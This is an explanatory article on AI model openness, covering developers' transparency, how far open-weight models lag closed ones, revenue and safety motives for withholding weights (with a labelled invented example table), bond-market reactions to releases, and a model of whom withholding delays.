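
Meta's transparency score fell by almost half between two flagship models, both released with open weights. A company can therefore become much more secretive without withholding any weights, so weight releases alone are not enough to track changes in openness.

Some companies told the researchers why they withheld information. For 27 items, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it wanted to "protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that disclosing how much computing it used could give competitors an idea of its approach and could also help "bad actors" work out more of it. Both answers are fairly believable, because admitting to protecting trade secrets wins a company little goodwill. Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed least about computing power for the models thought to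 have used the most. This fits a competitive motive well, since rivals would most like to copy the most expensive methods.

Revenue doesn't always encourage secrecy. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it may want to know about the training data before it pays. But all four companies wrote their own reports, which raises scores, and some had less to protect. IBM could say its model cost about $10 million to build, which is small compared with frontier models.

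### How far behind the open models are

A common claim is that leading AI companies keep their models closed while companies that are behind release theirs openly. Testing this requires measuring who is ahead. Analysts usually measure an open-weight model's lag as the time between when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high on the same test and when the open model's weights were released.

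Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag for major releases since May 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 had trailed by 71 days at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 by 130 days in 2025.

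Other measurements give longer lags, depending on the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index, slightly more than the three months it found earlier. Barry finds a longer lag for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests may be a better guide to real ability.

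Trends are even less certain. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through one popular index and found that open models' lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin didn't believe it, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, the best open model was still about three months behind by Raschka's measurement.

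All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader finishes a model in March and releases it in June, its open rivals appear three months closer than they are.

### Do leaders close and followers open?

According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. This is what the claim predicts, though the claim works less well for individual companies.

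Several companies kept their best models closed even though they didn't lead the field, including Mistral, Amazon and Writer in 2025. On 20 April 2026, Alibaba released a closed preview of Qwen3.6 Max, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI scores Qwen3.6 Max at 150.2 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. The difference is too small to show which is better, but Alibaba's closed model was probably no better than the one Moonshot let anyone download.

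Meta's distance from the frontier doesn't explain its choices either, because the company made opposite decisions at similar distances. It released the weights of Llama 3.1 when that model was 71 days behind the frontier. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which on Epoch AI's scores had reached a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed about two months earlier. The two lags come from different indexes.

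Leading companies also release the weights of some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while its closed GPT-5 scored 150.0. The claim is therefore more accurate for models than for companies. Developers publish weaker models, and every open-weight release for which Raschka gives a figure was at least two months behind.

Even this is partly true by definition, since the gap between open and closed models exists only because the leaders keep their weights private. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Raschka's ranking, the gap would disappear.

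A company's rank can also be both a cause and a result of its policy. A leader has more sales and more valuable methods to protect, which gives it a reason to close its models. But a closed model can also help a company stay ahead, because the income pays for more chips and rivals learn less about how the model works. Openness can lower a company's rank by helping competitors catch up, or raise it by bringing in free improvements and good researchers. Money also complicates the comparison, since a rich company can more easily train a leading model and can wait longer for customers to pay for it.

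The order of events gives a little evidence about whether a company's rank influences its openness. OpenAI already had an exceptionally capable model when it withheld GPT-3, and Baidu opened its models after losing ground, so rank seems to have influenced policy in both cases. But Meta planned a closed model after falling behind with Llama 4, which is the opposite of what we would expect if falling behind made companies more open.

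### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a finished model, and that it would lose three-quarters of its sales if it did, because other companies could host the model and charge less. A large loss is plausible, because *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies in which open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones.

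Publishing would also attract more users, some of whom would buy the developer's other products, and outside programmers would improve the model for free. It would also force a rival to cut its prices, leaving the rival with less money to compete. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fear that cheap open models will wipe out the leading laboratories' profit margins in this way.

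All the figures in this table are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| | 8 months behind the best model | 4 months behind | 1 month behind | 1 month behind, with an equally good free rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales if the model stays closed | 20 | 100 | 400 | 60 |
| Sales lost by publishing | 15 | 75 | 300 | 45 |
| Gain from new users | 25 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Gain from outside improvements | 15 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
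| Gain from a rival's lower prices | 5 | 25 | 65 | 5 |
| Gains minus lost sales | +30 | +15 | −140 | +10 |
| Better choice | Publish | Publish | Keep closed | Publish |

The benefits of publishing grow as the model gets better, but the lost sales grow faster, because customers will pay far more for a model close to the best. Keeping the model closed becomes the better choice at some point as its lag behind the best model shrinks from four months to one.

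In the last column, the model is as good as in the column before, but a competitor has already given away an equally good one. The developer can no longer charge much for its model, so it has little to lose by giving it away too. Both the model's lead over the best free model and its distance behind the best closed one therefore matter. The first row can also differ greatly between companies with equally good models. Meta, for example, had almost no model sales to lose in 2024 because it made its money from advertising.

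A developer worried about safety would also weigh marginal risk, which would rise as the model approached the frontier and fall once an equally capable rival was free to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the open-weight developer Z.ai helped to write, argues that developers of open models should react to signs of danger earlier than developers of closed ones. Safety and revenue can therefore change a developer's decision at about the same point, and which one did can't be inferred from a company's rank alone.

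### How bond markets reacted

Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed AI to have different effects on the economy. He tracked yields on US government bonds around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of leading models, nearly all of them closed.

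Björkegren found the same for closed models, with long-term yields falling by about 0.1 percentage points around the median release. Yields rose by about as much around the median open release, and the effect was roughly zero when he combined the two groups. Corporate bonds moved similarly.

In economic theory, people who expect either enormous wealth or extinction have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. On this reading, open releases made such extremes seem more likely to investors, and closed releases made them seem less likely, which is strange because both kinds of model use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may instead expect the profits from open models to go to different people, or that companies may borrow more to build their own systems around models they can download.

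The results depend on release dates being unrelated to whatever else was moving bond yields. But developers choose those dates, sometimes in response to each other. OpenAI released gpt-oss, which counts as open, and GPT-5, which counts as closed, two days apart, so the periods Björkegren measured for them overlap almost completely. His main method allows for overlaps only by assuming that the effects of the two releases add up. In some checks, he couldn't clearly distinguish the rise around open releases from the general trend, but the difference between open and closed releases was more robust.

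Björkegren found no meaningful difference in investors' reactions based on how far a model trailed the frontier, or between Chinese and other open models. This is some evidence that investors were reacting to openness itself and not just to open models being weaker, though 47 releases are too few to settle the question.

The study concerns investors' beliefs, so it can't show why a company published or withheld a model. Share prices would be more relevant to the revenue explanation. Björkegren found hints that American technology shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

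### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model protects people only if it slows down those who would misuse it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a closed model or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, often lack the attackers' resources.

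Each group has a rate, λ, at which its members find an adequate substitute for a withheld model. After t years, a fraction e^(−λt) of the group still has no substitute, and these are the people an immediate release would have helped. Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At those rates, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute after one year of withholding, so the policy would hold back a larger share of the people it was meant to protect.

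This doesn't make release the better policy, because opportunistic attackers have hardly any other way to get such a model, so nearly all of them would gain from a release. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often it is best depends heavily on the range of values Commey allows.

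Early access works only if defenders use the model before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose early access lasts six months and defenders need three months on average (both figures are invented). With Commey's rate for attackers, a typical defender has about a 74% chance of being protected in time. If defenders need a year on average, this falls to about 32%. A programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing therefore depends at least as much on how quickly its members repair their software as on how well Anthropic guards the model.

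Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other, which is a weakness when applying it to AI in 2026. When a competitor publishes a similar AI model, everyone can download it on the same day, including the opportunistic attackers. Open models are about four months behind on general tests, so withholding a model may delay all three groups by months, not by the year or more in Commey's baseline. The delay would be longer for hacking, where open models are further behind.

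The model ranks policies by their benefit to society, so it can show when withholding would be justified but not why a company did it. Commey does assume that a private laboratory would maximize its profit minus χ times the harm its AI model causes, where χ is the share of that harm the laboratory counts as its own. A laboratory with a χ of zero considers only profit, and one with a χ of one counts all the harm. Both might withhold the same AI model, and outsiders can't observe χ.
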